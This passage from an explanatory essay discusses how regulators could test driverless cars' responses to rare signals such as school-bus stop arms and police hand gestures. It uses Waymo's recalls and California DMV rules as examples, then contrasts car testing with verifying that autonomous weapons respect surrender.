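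Each class would also need a count of encounters. Austin's 23 violations are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because the district's figure leaves out the times a Waymo car waited properly. Waymo could supply the missing number from its cars' records, and bus cameras could provide a human baseline if someone counted both the drivers who stopped and those who did not.

Evidence would accumulate much faster for some situations than for others. If regulators accepted at most one failure per 1,000 stopped school buses, they would want about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a failure. A fleet that met 200 such buses a day would need 15 school days. If the same fleet met ten rolling roadblocks a month, it would take two and a half years to reach even the 299 failure-free encounters needed to support a 1 percent limit on the failure rate, so testers would have to stage most of them. It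 may also be hard to tell which software updates call for a new test, since a tester might not have realized that the change behind the school-bus fault had anything to do with stop arms.

Regulators can restrict a car that misses a strict threshold for rare signals without banning it. A ban could keep a useful car off the road. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars over the same distance. California left Waymo's cars on ordinary streets, and Austin's schools asked for a pause only at certain hours. Restrictions like these suit signals that appear in predictable places or at predictable times. But a police officer may have to direct traffic at any junction after a crash or a power cut, so no area is obviously safe for a car that cannot obey hand signals.

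Electronic messages could partly replace gestures in such emergencies. In April 2026, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that include time limits. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can have a company direct its cars out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. These limits cover the company's response and don't set a standard for how accurately a car interprets a raised hand. Two minutes is also too long for an officer facing a car that has just started to move.

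### Differences from war

An autonomous weapon could easily have a similar priority fault. It might recognise a surrender and hold fire, then attack because another rule, such as protecting a nearby unit, outranked the rule to hold fire. Testers would find this only if they kept watching after the weapon first held fire.

In many other ways, driverless cars have an easier task than autonomous weapons. Officers and flaggers use standard signals, usually wear uniforms or bright clothing, and rarely have a reason to deceive a car. A car that is unsure can usually accept a delay and stop to ask for help, an option that a weapon often lacks.

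Driverless cars also fail in front of witnesses. Bus cameras, passengers and police recorded Waymo's failures, and the company reported no collisions in the cases that led to its school-bus and construction-zone recalls. Regulators could therefore discover a fault after deployment and order a correction before anyone was hurt. An army cannot count on early failures being harmless, because a system that misses a surrender may kill the person surrendering.

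Different people also judge driverless cars and autonomous weapons. A school district could complain about Waymo, a state agency could take its cars off the freeway, and a federal regulator published the cause of the fault. The people most at risk from an autonomous weapon are enemy soldiers, who have no such agency to complain to, and the army that uses the weapon usually holds the records of the weapon's mistakes.
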